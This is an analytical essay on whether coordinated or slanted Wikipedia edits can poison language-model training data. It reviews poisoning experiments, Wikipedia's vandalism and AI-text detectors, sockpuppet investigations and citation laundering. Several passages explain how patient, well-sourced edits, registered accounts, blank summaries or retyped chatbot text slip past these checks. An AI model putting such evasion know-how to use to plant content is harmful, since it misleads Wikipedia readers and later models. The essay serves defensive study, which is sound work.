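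The number of planted documents may still matter for opinions, at least before instruction tuning. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the table's percentages can be converted to token counts. Their 65-million-parameter model, at the middle dose, trained on about 260,000 planted tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. Their 709-million-parameter model, at the lowest dose, trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points, even though it saw 11 times as much other text. Other pairs match less well, and larger models may learn more from each example. After instruction tuning, the smaller model's shift was 5.5 points and the larger model's was 1.5.

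### Narrow subjects

The effect of a slanted account probably depends on its share of the corpus's text on that question, not its share of the whole corpus. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the results so far. Zhang and colleagues divided their 0.1% among 100 comparisons, so each one got about 0.001% of training, or a million tokens. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested the same proportion. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the study reports that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with vaccine misinformation, in 2,000 invented articles, increased harmful content by 4.8%.

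On an obscure question, a few paragraphs could be a large part of what a model has to learn from. Suppose a corpus contains 20 passages about a regional supermarket's policy on eggs. If someone adds a section on the policy to the supermarket's Wikipedia article, and four mirrors of the article survive deduplication, the corpus gains five copies of that section, which make up a fifth of the 25 passages on the subject. They would be a far smaller share of the passages on a widely discussed question, such as whether it is wrong to keep hens in cages.

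Many of the campaign's edits concern specific subjects, such as one restaurant chain's welfare pledges or one politician's voting record, and they plausibly affect what some models say about those subjects. Brazilek and colleagues asked models mostly about particular companies and politicians. They did not test whether a model had become more sympathetic to animals in general, although their paper is subtitled *How Wikipedia advocacy shapes LLM values*.

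Even on a narrow subject, a model may need to see a claim many times before it learns it. Zhang and colleagues filled 100 million tokens with about 4,000 planted conversations, so they must have repeated each one hundreds of times. Graf and colleagues used 40 texts for each pair of brands. At roughly 50 tokens per text, even the lowest dose had their largest model train on each one about 260 times. A model might train on a new Wikipedia paragraph only once or twice, plus any copies that survive on other sites, and none of these experiments tested so few repetitions.

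An experiment needing fairly little compute could settle much of this. Researchers could train two small models on the same open corpus, one with the 115 articles as they stood before the campaign and one with the edited versions. They could then instruction-tune both models and ask them the same questions about eggs. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four servers to train each of their 1.3-billion-parameter models.

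## Automatic detection of damaging edits and machine-written text

A planted sentence can influence a model only if it stays on Wikipedia until someone copies it. On English Wikipedia, automated edit filters check each edit before the site saves it, a bot reverts some of the worst edits within seconds, and a scoring model ranks the rest so that volunteers can start with the most suspicious. These tools are good at catching insults and nonsense, but a sourced paragraph from an advocate working patiently would probably pass all of them, and more accurate versions of the same tools would let it through too.

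### Filters and ClueBot NG

An edit filter is a rule written by experienced volunteers, such as one that catches a new account deleting most of an article. The site applies it when an editor presses save. The strictest response is to block the edit, according to *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes on the filters. The editor then sees a message and can report a mistake. A filter can also tag the edit for patrollers, the volunteers who review new changes, or just log it. *Wichtige Fragen* gives logging as the recommended setting for testing a new filter, since a badly written rule could block many good edits.

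Filters catch only edits that match the rules people wrote for them. ClueBot NG, which has worked on English Wikipedia since 2010, instead learns from examples that volunteers have sorted into vandalism and constructive edits. Its user page, *User:ClueBot NG*, describes the steps. The software counts how many good and bad edits in the examples added each word, and uses these counts to calculate the probability that the word signals vandalism. It does the same for two-word phrases. A neural network combines these probabilities with other statistics about the edit to produce a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the bot reverts the edit, usually within about ten seconds. Damage that lasts ten seconds has roughly one chance in 260,000 of being live when a monthly dump copies the page.

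The operators set the threshold by choosing the false-positive rate they will accept, which is the percentage of constructive edits that the bot misclassifies as vandalism. The bot catches about 55% of vandalism at a rate of 0.25%, and about 40% at 0.1%, the setting listed in a June 2024 copy of the page.

Suppose 500 out of 10,000 edits are vandalism. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the bot removes 200 of them and about 10 good edits. At 0.25%, it removes 275 of them and about 24 good edits. The looser setting therefore catches 75 more bad edits but wrongly reverts about 14 more good ones. The people who made those good edits, many of them probably newcomers, may get a vandalism warning.

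These percentages are easy to misread. In the example above, 8% of the bot's reverts are mistakes. In the bot approval request for ClueBot NG, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), one editor took 0.25% to be the share of reverts that were mistakes.

The real share is lower because the bot makes further checks before reverting an edit. It doesn't revert people on a list of trusted users, or anyone with enough edits and few enough warnings. It also won't normally revert the same person on the same page twice in a day. These checks protect good editors from the bot's errors, but a vandal can often get an edit past the bot by saving it again, and an account with a long harmless history is largely exempt.

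### Scoring the edits that remain

Patrollers can't read every edit, so they need a way to decide which to read first. In 2015, Wikimedia introduced the Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES), which estimated how likely each edit was to be damaging. ORES used a separate model for each of the 28 languages it covered and relied partly on lists of rude and informal words, which volunteers had to compile for each language.

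Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*, describe a replacement that covers 47 languages with one model. It produces a revert-risk score, an estimate of the probability that someone will revert the edit, from four kinds of input:

- the sentences that the edit inserts, removes or alters, along with the article's title, each of which a multilingual language model converts into scores
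- counts of what changed, such as words, punctuation, references and tables
- information about the editor, including whether they have an account
- the language of the article

The training labels come from Wikipedia's edit history. Edits are labeled bad if someone reverted them and good otherwise, so nobody has to sort examples by hand. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained the model on 8.6 million edits from the first half of 2022, of which editors had reverted 8%, and tested it on 1.1 million from the following week. They left out edits that create new pages, so the model does not cover slanted new articles.

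Trokhymovych and colleagues also had to deal with edit wars, in which people repeatedly revert each other. If a vandal undoes a patroller's repair, the history records the repair as a reverted edit, and the model would learn to treat repairs as bad edits. They therefore removed from their data any revert that the next edit undid.

The table compares the new model with ORES in the languages that both cover. The first row gives the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen reverted edit above a randomly chosen kept one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

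| | ORES | Revert-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks a reverted edit above a kept one | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Share of flagged edits that editors reverted, when the model catches 75% of reverts | 22% | 28% |
| How many times as often it flags unregistered editors as registered ones | 20.0 | 9.5 |

The improvement is modest. A rule that flags every edit by an unregistered user, and no other edits, scores 0.75 on the first measure.

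As a baseline for the last row, editors in the test data reverted unregistered people 7.9 times as often as registered ones. ORES greatly exaggerated that difference, while the new model exaggerates it slightly. Trokhymovych and colleagues also built a version that uses no information about the editor. It flagged unregistered people only 3.1 times as often, but its ranking score fell to 0.84, no better than that of ORES, and they chose the more accurate version. In that version, the editor's registration status affects the score more than any other input, so a group that wants its edits to look safer can start by registering accounts.

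### Turning a score into a decision

A score does nothing until someone chooses the level at which to act. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request*, staff calculated thresholds for more than two dozen Wikipedias, for a dashboard that shows suspicious edits to volunteers. They accepted a false-positive rate of 15%, far higher than ClueBot NG's, because a person looks at each edit before anything happens to it. For German Wikipedia, this meant flagging everything that scored above 0.56:

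| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Editors reverted the edit | 108,265 | 26,904 |
| Editors kept the edit | 486,875 | 2,759,048 |

The model caught 108,265 of the 135,169 reverted edits, or 80%. But only 18% of the edits it flagged had been reverted, so a patroller checking them would open four or five acceptable edits for each bad one. This is still much faster than checking edits at random, since only one in 25 was reverted.

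Results vary widely between languages. On Malay Wikipedia, the same false-positive rate required a threshold of 0.94, and the model caught only 30% of reverted edits. On Urdu Wikipedia, fewer than one flagged edit in 100 had been reverted, because editors there reverted only 0.2% of all edits. Urdu Wikipedia may attract little vandalism, or it may have few people removing it. The labels look the same in both cases, which is a problem for a model that learns to identify damage from reverts.

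Wikimedia also offers Automoderator, a tool that automatically reverts edits whose revert-risk score passes a threshold. It could help many communities, because hardly any have their own bot like ClueBot NG. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* lists only nine Wikipedias with volunteer-maintained bots. According to the discussion there, the Bulgarian bot had not run since August 2025 and the Portuguese one apparently not since 2020. Spanish Wikipedia has already replaced its bot with Automoderator.

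Staff had estimated from Indonesian Wikipedia that a threshold of 0.65 would give an error rate of about 10%, and 0.87 about 1%. They applied the 0.87 threshold to one week of edits on Simple English Wikipedia, an edition in basic English, in January 2026. Automoderator would have reverted about 580 of the 4,508 edits in the sample. The existing bot had reverted about 32, and everyone on the site combined had reverted 509. Even if Automoderator had caught all 509, at least 70 of its reverts, or about one in eight, would have removed edits that editors had left in place. A staff member concluded that the Indonesian threshold probably didn't suit Simple English.

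Some of those 70 edits may have been bad without anyone noticing. The staff member doubted that editors were missing many, but a test that uses past reverts as the right answer can't measure how many they missed.

### Why slanted edits get low scores

A revert-risk score predicts whether editors will revert an edit, so it reflects harm only when harm leads them to revert. If editors revert 3% of slanted additions that have good citations and a calm tone, a model that recognises these additions perfectly should still estimate a 3% chance of a revert, which is below the 4% average in the German data. The real scores run higher because training gave extra weight to reverted edits, but the ranking of edits would be much the same. More data and a better model would bring the estimate closer to 3%, which would still not mark these additions as risky.

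The labels also miss slant that editors fix in the usual ways, by rewording the text or adding the other side. In the sample record that Trokhymovych and colleagues print, as in Joubert's count, an edit counts as reverted only if a later revision restored the earlier text exactly. A one-sided paragraph that editors later balanced therefore counts as a good edit in training.

The same thing happens with unchallenged edits. If most of the Pro-Animal Wikipedians' 125 edits are still in place when Wikimedia next trains the model, they will count as examples of edits that needed no attention. The model also scores edits one at a time. The inputs that Trokhymovych and colleagues describe include no information about what an account has added to other pages, so similar additions to 115 pages would get 115 separate, and probably low, scores.

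One alternative is to train on edits that fix bias. Editors often write "NPOV", short for neutral point of view, in the summary of such a change, and researchers have collected pairs of sentences from before and after. In *WETBench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the two versions apart. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance on whole English paragraphs and on Vietnamese sentences. The examples would also be of limited use against a careful campaign, because most of these fixes are small changes of wording. In the English sentences, editors deleted 14% of the words on average and added 7%. A paragraph can slant an article through its choice of true facts without containing any biased wording.

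### Machine-written text

A chatbot can write a fluent paragraph with footnotes in seconds, so anyone who wants to add hundreds of them to Wikipedia no longer has to find people to write them. The spelling and tone of these paragraphs give ClueBot NG few signs that an edit is damaging.

The best evidence on what such text contains comes from Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings university classes and other newcomers to Wikipedia and accounts for about 19% of new active editors on the English edition. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, published in January 2026, the organisation used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to check all 3,078 articles created through its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, none from before the release of ChatGPT. About half of Wiki Education's staff then spent a month checking those articles by hand.

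Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented sources, though staff had expected to find them. More often, a plausible sentence cited a real and relevant publication that did not contain the information. More than two thirds of the flagged articles failed verification in this way, and in most of the flagged articles nearly every cited sentence did. The text often looked fine at first, and when staff proposed deleting some of the worst articles, other Wikipedia editors objected and removed several of the proposals.

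Wiki Education does not describe a matching check of the 2,900 articles that Pangram did not flag. Students also misread sources without a chatbot's help, so it is unclear how much of the failure rate chatbots cause. The rate also applies only to chatbots available up to mid-2025, and newer ones may cite more accurately. In its mid-2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), Wiki Education says that chatbots' citations still frequently fail, but it gives no new figure.

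For coordinated editing, the time it takes to check articles matters more than the exact rate. Staff spent far longer repairing these articles than they estimated the students had spent creating them. A patroller who checked only that the footnotes led to real publications would have passed most of these articles.

### English Wikipedia's rules

English Wikipedia began with the most obvious cases. In August 2025, as 404 Media reported in *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, editors gave administrators the power to delete certain machine-written articles immediately, without the usual week of discussion. The grounds include plainly bogus citations and leftover chatbot phrasing, such as "Here is your article about". Heise online explains in *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* that such phrasing shows the submitter hadn't read the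 article through. Anyone who proofreads can remove the phrasing, and the Wiki Education audit suggests that the citation criterion would miss most machine-written articles.

Under a guideline that followed on 24 November 2025, editors should not use language models to write new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). They could still use a chatbot to expand existing articles, which a campaign like the animal welfare one would want to do.

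Editors closed this gap on 20 March 2026. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using them to generate or rewrite article content. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 people took part in the discussion and that support was overwhelming. Translation from other Wikipedias is still allowed under separate rules. Editors could also ask a model to suggest "refinements" to their own writing. They had narrowed that term to "basic copyedits" by the time Boing Boing published *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) a week later. German Wikipedia had gone further in February, when editors voted 208 to 108 for a ban that also covers discussion pages (The Decoder, *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026).

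The English guideline is hard to enforce because it does not allow sanctions for style alone. Some people write like chatbots, so an accuser needs more evidence. The guideline suggests checking whether the text meets the ordinary content policies and reviewing the editor's recent work.

The rule with the most force is presumptive removal, which editors had adopted by June 2026. Once they have established that someone has a history of using AI, others can revert that person's additions to articles without reviewing each one. Wikipedia's presumptive removal guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, sets three conditions:

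1. The editor is blocked for AI use, has become inactive, has admitted the use and agreed to a clean-up, or is the subject of a noticeboard discussion that reached consensus for removal.
2. If there is a block, the editor has had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal is under way.
3. The contributions match, in timing and pattern, edits that were very likely machine-written.

If the person is the only significant author of an article, editors can propose deleting the whole article, and an administrator deletes it after five days unless someone objects. Anyone can restore removed text, but they must first check all of it against its sources and take responsibility for it.

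This reverses the burden that Wiki Education faced, because whoever wants to keep the text now has to check it. It is also the only rule here that treats a person's edits as a group. It would help against a campaign that used a chatbot carelessly and got caught, even after the accounts had stopped editing. It can't be used to remove similar edits that people wrote themselves.

Software now supports these rules. English Wikipedia added an edit filter for possible AI-written text in December 2025 and one for citations that may have come from a chatbot in September 2026. The same month, the site's visual editor began warning people who paste in text that contains a chatbot's hidden formatting data. Retyping the text, or pasting it through a plain text editor first, would presumably avoid the warning.

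### What detectors miss

Most tests of AI detectors use text generated from a simple prompt, such as a request for an article on machine learning. Wikipedia editors are more likely to use a chatbot for narrower tasks, so Quaremba and colleagues built WETBench around three of them: writing a paragraph from supplied sources, summarising an article for its opening section, and rewording a biased passage. They tested eight detectors in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese on equal numbers of human and machine texts, so guessing would be right half the time.

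Detectors trained on similar examples were right 78% of the time on average, compared with 58% for detectors without that training. Summaries were the easiest to classify, with the trained detectors right 89% of the time. Reworded single sentences were the hardest, at 61% to 65%, because they kept most of the human writer's words.

If 5% of new passages are machine-written and a detector is right 78% of the time on both human and machine-written text, it would flag 39 of the 50 machine-written passages in every 1,000, along with 209 of the 950 human ones. About five out of six flags would be wrong. In *TSM-Bench*, Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 12 detectors and concluded that most are too unreliable for automatic use on a site like Wikipedia. But they found that detectors trained on realistic editing tasks also work on simple ones, and not the reverse, so better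 training data should help.

Neither benchmark appears to include Pangram, which may well be better. When researchers ran it on student edits from 2015 up to the launch of ChatGPT, it classified all of them as human. But it made mistakes on bibliographies and outlines, and it may do worse on text from outside Wikipedia. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. Its raw counts came from an open version of Pangram, and the raw share for the years before chatbots was well above the corrected estimate. A corpus builder who deleted every flagged page would therefore also lose some human writing.

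Wiki Education can measure false alarms on old text but says it has no good way to measure how much machine-written text Pangram misses, and tools that disguise such text are improving. It does not treat a flag as proof, both for this reason and because it cares about whether the sources support the text. Staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the author to quote the source passage that supports each claim. If the author can, the text may go back. This is a better test than guessing who wrote a sentence, and it would catch most of the articles in the 2025 audit. But an advocate who had picked accurate facts from real sources could pass it with every sentence.

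## Finding accounts run by the same people

Editors may have grounds to remove an edit that looks fine by itself if the person behind it has deceived them. The usual deception is running sockpuppets, and English Wikipedia's volunteers have a formal procedure for proving it. The procedure works well against people who are careless or in a hurry, but it is much weaker against a patient operator and weaker still against a group of real people who each use their own account.

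Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy allows someone to use a second account to edit, for instance, articles on a subject that is controversial within their family. It prohibits using multiple accounts to deceive, for example by getting around a block or splitting up an editing history so that nobody notices the pattern.

### From the report to the clean-up

An investigation starts when an editor opens a public case that names the accounts and explains why one person seems to control them. The evidence goes on the case page, where the accused can read it. According to Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page, private material such as emails should instead go to the checkusers, the few editors with access to technical data.

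Most of the public evidence that accounts are run by the same people comes from their behaviour. Two accounts might edit the same obscure articles, use the same odd phrases in their edit summaries, or never be active at the same time. One similarity is weak evidence, because people with a shared interest naturally edit the same pages, but several together are stronger evidence.

The editor who opens the case can also request a technical check. According to Wikipedia's guide to filing sockpuppet investigations, a volunteer clerk endorses or declines the request. If the clerk declines, or nobody asked for a check, the decision rests on the other evidence, so an administrator can block accounts based on behaviour alone.

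Administrators normally block confirmed sockpuppets indefinitely and may also block the main account. If checkusers catch someone sockpuppeting at least twice more after an indefinite block, that person counts as banned from the site. *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports almost 28,000 known "sockmasters", people who have run two or more accounts deceptively.

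A block stops an account from editing but leaves its text in place. Wikipedia's policy lets editors revert anything a person adds while evading a block. For one persistent offender, the instructions on Wikipedia's long-term abuse page are to revert every edit, "even if not obviously bad". The policy doesn't cover edits made before a person's first block, so someone has to review those one by one. This review often doesn't happen, according to *Damage Done*, a 2026 report by the advocacy group ADL.

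### What the technical check can see

Besides an account's IP addresses, a checkuser can see details that a browser sends about itself and the device it runs on. Developers' notes on Wikimedia Phabricator describe saving these details when someone edits, logs in or creates an account, then deleting them after 90 days. A participant in another Phabricator discussion explains that checkusers often know persistent offenders well enough to recognise their browser details. In March 2026, developers were also working on storing connection fingerprints, under the task *Store x-is-browser, x-ja3n and x-ja4h CDN header values*. These fingerprints describe how a program connects to the site and are harder to fake than a browser's name.

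Two accounts with the same IP address may belong to colleagues in one office, while one person using a laptop at home and a phone on a mobile network may look like two people. A check can find a technical link between two accounts but can't prove that they are unconnected.

The 90-day limit also helps anyone who stops editing early. Suppose three accounts work on a group of articles in January and February and then go quiet. If nobody opens a case until July, the stored data will be gone, and the case will depend on the accounts' behaviour.

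Checkusers must have a good reason to check a particular account, so a case usually depends on an editor noticing something first. By March 2026, Wikimedia had finished *Display suggested investigations to CheckUsers*, a project that uses signals from the site to point checkusers to suspicious accounts. This should reduce their reliance on editors' reports, at least for accounts that leave technical traces.

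### Temporary accounts

Outsiders used to trace edits through unregistered editors' IP addresses, linking some to the offices of the United States Congress. In November 2025, Wikipedia began showing the generated names of temporary accounts instead of those addresses. According to Wikipedia's information page on temporary accounts, when someone first edits without logging in, the site places a cookie, a small identifying file, in their browser. It attributes later edits from that browser to the same account, even if the IP address changes. The account expires after 90 days. People can get a new one sooner by clearing their cookies or switching browsers, but the site allows only six new temporary accounts per IP address in 24 hours, at least ten minutes apart.

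Administrators and editors with a special permission can still see the IP addresses. The Signpost (2025) described this permission shortly before the launch. The software keeps each address for 90 days after the edit. Everyone else, including journalists and corpus builders, can no longer see new addresses.

The change helps investigators follow a person whose phone keeps switching IP addresses, because that person now keeps one name instead of looking like several editors. But checkusers generally won't publicly connect a registered account to a temporary one, because this would reveal the registered person's IP address to everyone with permission to see temporary accounts' IP addresses. The published findings of a case may therefore leave out edits that the same person made while logged out. Revised rules from December 2025 also prohibit naming a temporary account's IP address in a block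 reason, according to Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*.

*Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis*, a staff analysis on Wikimedia Phabricator, compared the 30 days before and after temporary accounts were introduced on four large sites, including English Wikipedia. It found no significant change in the number of edits, the share made by unregistered people, or the total number of blocks, though a smaller share of blocks were on IP addresses. This is reassuring about ordinary vandalism, but the block count doesn't include groups that nobody detects. Thirty days is also too short to show how deleting IP addresses after 90 days affects investigations.

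### The 2026 midterm accounts

On 21 September 2026, an account called 4hgoat rewrote the "Political positions" section of the article on Amish Shah, the Democratic candidate for Congress in Arizona's 1st district. *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes the edits. It was published by Indicator, which investigates digital deception. The account removed a description of Shah as a moderate Democrat known for working across party lines. It wrote instead that he had appeared on a 2019 health care panel organised by the Democratic Socialists of America and had previously supported Medicare for All, a plan for public health insurance. A week later, the account added that opponents had called Shah a socialist, which Republicans were doing in advertisements and speeches.

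The new version stayed up in some form for 17 days, until an administrator restored the earlier wording on 8 October. People viewed the page about 10,800 times during that period. Text that lasts 17 days also has a better than even chance of appearing in a monthly dump.

Nine accounts made 163 edits to pages about competitive races in the ten weeks before the election. Most tried to alter the pages of candidates in five Republican-held districts that Democrats were targeting. Administrators have blocked these nine accounts and four others. Technical data showed that some had shared devices and locations. Others were identified because they tried to restore text within minutes or hours after administrators blocked an earlier account that had done the same.

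The operator was probably impatient because of election day. Someone hoping to influence a model trained the following year could have waited a month, then tried again from a different device with different wording. Much of the text would also have been hard to challenge without the evidence about the accounts. An honest editor could have added the panel and the Medicare position to Shah's article if the sources supported them, and the slant came largely from what 4hgoat deleted.

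### Matching accounts by their edit summaries

Researchers have tried to automate the behavioural part of an investigation. Raszewski and De Kock (2025) collected 23,610 English Wikipedia investigations for *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*. For comparison, they added edits that other people had made to the same articles during the same period, aiming for two per sockpuppet edit.

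Earlier systems combined all the old cases and learned what sockpuppets have in common. But each operator has personal habits, and a new case may include only a dozen short writing samples. Meta-learning is meant to produce a model that can learn a new person's habits quickly. Raszewski and De Kock started with a general model, copied it, and trained the copy briefly on one old case. They then moved the general model's parameters a fifth of the way towards the copy's, and repeated this over 12,194 cases.

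They tested the result on 1,355 other cases. For each one, they trained the model on edits by the group's most active account, mixed with edits by uninvolved people, and had it pick out the edits of the group's other accounts. This test is harder than those in earlier studies, which trained on a mixture of the group's accounts, but it is closer to a real investigation. The table compares meta-learning with training on the new case alone and with first training one model on all the old cases together. Guessing would score 0.5 in the first row.

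| | New case only | Old cases combined first | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks a sockpuppet edit above another person's | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Share of flagged edits that sockpuppets made | 60% | 51% | 69% |
| Share of sockpuppet edits that the model flags | 70% | 75% | 71% |

Meta-learning helps mainly by reducing false alarms, and it helps just as much in cases with only 10 to 20 sockpuppet edits. But the model's scores are still too low to justify a block, and they imply that it flags roughly one in six edits by innocent people. Sockpuppets made about a third of the edits in the test data. If they made 1% of the edits to a set of articles, about 24 out of 25 flags would be wrong. However, administrators judge accounts rather than single edits, and combining the results across an account's edits should work better.

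The model uses only the article's title and the edit summary, a short note such as "fixed typo", and not the text that the edit changed. Almost a quarter of the edits had no summary, and sockpuppets made nearly two thirds of those. A group that leaves its summaries blank or writes conventional ones is hard to distinguish from other editors.

Raszewski and De Kock did not test the model on text rewritten by a language model, and they expect future sockpuppet groups to use language models to hide their style. I think this is the most serious limitation, since a chatbot can write summaries in a different voice for each account with almost no effort. They also warn that the method could expose people who keep a second account for their own safety. They conclude that it cannot replace human investigators but could supply extra evidence or suggest accounts to investigate.

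Another approach is to compare what the edits mean. *Identifying Sock Puppets on Wikipedia* (2024), by the think tank ISD, tried this by grouping similar edits. Comparing meaning should be better at matching accounts that promote the same claim in different words, but it can also match honest editors who agree with each other.

### Real people with one account each

Suppose 20 members of an advocacy group each register one account at home and agree on a list of articles to improve. They share no devices or IP addresses, and each has their own writing style. A technical check would correctly find no link between the accounts, since each belongs to a different person. Wikimedia researchers note that even a group of accounts run by one person is very hard to find, because often none of its edits would warrant a block.

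Wikipedia's rule against canvassing covers only recruitment to discussions, but its sockpuppetry policy prohibits recruiting people, on Wikipedia or elsewhere, to influence Wikipedia's decisions. A 2005 Arbitration Committee ruling lets editors treat several accounts as one person when settling a dispute if they can't tell whether the accounts belong to one person or to several with similar habits. People with close connections should disclose those connections if they edit the same articles.

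These rules are hard to apply without seeing the invitation. Editors had evidence when they banned Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder, who had tried to recruit followers to help change its rules, as Techdirt recounts. But a message in a private chat group leaves no record on Wikipedia for an investigator to find.

The rules also deal mainly with disputes, and a group that adds sourced paragraphs to many quiet articles may never get into one. It is unclear whether adding a paragraph that nobody disputes counts as influencing a decision. Investigators look for shared pages among the first things they check, but the Pro-Animal Wikipedians averaged about one edit per page, so their members can rarely have edited the same page for the campaign.

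### Filtering a corpus by author

A corpus builder can use the results of Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations without repeating them. Wikipedia publishes the names of confirmed sockpuppets and a list of each account's edits. The simplest filter would find the text those accounts added and remove it or flag it for review.

ISD found that the case archives have no consistent structure and need manual work. Raszewski and De Kock have done much of this work, and their public dataset lists the username, article, time and revision number of each edit. But the dataset is a snapshot, and they have promised to remove any user who asks, so a builder who relied on it alone would miss new cases and perhaps some old ones. The current list on Wikipedia is a better starting point.

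The list should cover only accounts that administrators blocked for sockpuppetry, since they also block people for insults or unsuitable usernames. Accounts blocked for using language models might deserve a separate list. The Signpost reported in October 2025 that the number of edits by these accounts was doubling about every 100 days.

Matching names to text takes more work, because an article's current revision shows only the name of the last person who edited the page. If a sockpuppet added a paragraph in May and someone else corrected a comma in June, a filter that checks only the last editor would miss the paragraph. The builder needs the full revision history to find out who first added each sentence. Joubert's work on French Wikipedia suggests that this is feasible for a large edition.

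Removing a blocked author's sentences can't restore what that author deleted. In Shah's article, this filter would remove the socialist panel, but the section still wouldn't call Shah a moderate. It would also remove good text, because some operators make useful edits to earn trust or keep one account for constructive work. Flagging the author's text is usually better, because a builder can then compare the article with an earlier revision or give the passage less weight.

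The delay between an edit and a block matters less because the list of blocked accounts can be newer than the text. Anyone who copied Shah's page in early October would have got 4hgoat's version, perhaps before the account was blocked, but could still catch it by checking the copy against a new list just before training. A builder using a copy as old as the one Ai2 used for Olmo 3 could draw on more than two years of later investigations.

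Some investigations come too late to keep the edits out of training data. One commercial operation edited for a decade before a journalist exposed it in January 2026, and any model trained in the meantime could have learned from its text. A builder who has kept the revision number of every article can still find the affected passages and leave them out of the next model's training data.

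## Claims that gain false support from citations

Wikipedia editors can remove a challenged claim that has no source, so a false claim usually lasts longer with a citation. It can get one in two ways. In circular sourcing, a claim enters Wikipedia without a source, an outside publication copies it, and an editor then cites that publication as the source. In citation laundering, someone publishes a claim elsewhere to cite it on Wikipedia. They may use a website made for the purpose, or pass the claim through a chain of outlets until it reaches one that editors accept as a source.

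Unlike laundering, circular sourcing is often unintentional. Everyone involved may be honest and each use only one account, so sockpuppet investigations don't stop it.

### How Wikipedia becomes its own source

In 2009, a Wikipedia editor gave the release year of the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, as 1991 instead of 1989. The BBC repeated the error in a 2011 article, which editors could then cite as a source. People repeatedly confirmed the 1989 date with primary sources, but the error was hard to remove because editors usually treat the BBC as reliable. Editors restored the correct year only after KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, covered the case in 2019, and they cited its story for the correction.

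The rules worked as written. Wikimedia Enterprise sums up the standard for judging contributions as "verifiability, not truth". A BBC article meets that standard, but a private reply from a manufacturer doesn't. For about ten years, a corpus builder who copied the page would probably have got the wrong year.

Circular sourcing can also make a hoax seem credible. According to *Alan MacMasters hoax*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the affair, British students edited the article on the electric toaster in February 2012 to say that a man named Alan MacMasters had invented it in 1893. A year later, one of them created a biography of the fictional Scotsman, which several newspapers and organisations went on to cite. Wikipedia then cited some of that coverage. The hoax lasted until July 2022, when a 15-year-old at a school in Kent raised the alarm, according to the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*. The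 biography was still up in 2020, when EleutherAI released the Pile, which includes English Wikipedia.

Deleting a circular claim from Wikipedia leaves copies elsewhere, which editors can later cite to restore it. In 2007, an editor wrote that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Another editor deleted the claim in 2010, but someone restored it in 2015, citing a source from 2011. Books have since used the word, so a model that calls a group of rabbits a fluffle is now describing real usage.

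If a claim appeared on Wikipedia before the publication cited for it, the publication may have copied the claim from Wikipedia. A dataset builder with the full revision history could flag every such claim, but most flags would probably be false alarms, since editors often add newer sources to old, accurate claims.

### Publishing the source first

Ron Stoner tested citation laundering on a small scale and published the results in 2026. He set up a website announcing that he had won the world championship of a real card game, which has no world championship as far as he knows. He then added a paragraph about his title to the game's Wikipedia article and cited the website. This took about 20 minutes and cost about $12. When he asked several AI chatbots who the world champion was, they named him.

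The chatbots found Stoner's claim by searching the web, so the test is not evidence of what they had learned in training. Stoner also does not describe testing the website alone, so it is unclear how much the Wikipedia edit contributed. The website might have been enough on such an obscure question.

Stoner predicts that models trained on Wikipedia while the edit was up will also learn the false title. This is possible, but the planted texts in the pretraining experiments appeared far more often than one Wikipedia paragraph would. The test does show that a weak footnote can go unnoticed for a long time. The edit stayed up from early 2025 until someone removed it minutes after Stoner published his account, so it will be in many monthly dumps. An easy way to test his prediction would be to ask later models the same question with web search turned off, although they may also have trained on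 his account.

### Links to the Pravda network

The largest documented set of suspicious citations leads to the Pravda network, several hundred websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* connects these sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. The network's top five sources in March 2026 were Russian state-sponsored outlets, including TASS, RIA Novosti and RT, according to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The European Union has sanctioned RIA Novosti and RT, but a footnote can still cite their reports through a Pravda site, under a less familiar name.

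DFRLab and CheckFirst, a Finnish company, searched Wikipedia for links to the Pravda network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links on 1,672 pages, leading to 162 of the network's sites.

| Language edition | Links |
|---|---|
| Russian | 922 |
| Ukrainian | 580 |
| English | 133 |
| French | 28 |
| Bashkir | 28 |
| Chinese | 25 |
| Tatar | 25 |
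| German | 19 |
| Polish | 17 |
| 35 others combined | 130 |

Russian and Ukrainian Wikipedia account for 79% of the links. English Wikipedia, which has more than six million articles, has only 133. The pace of new links across Wikipedia rose after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

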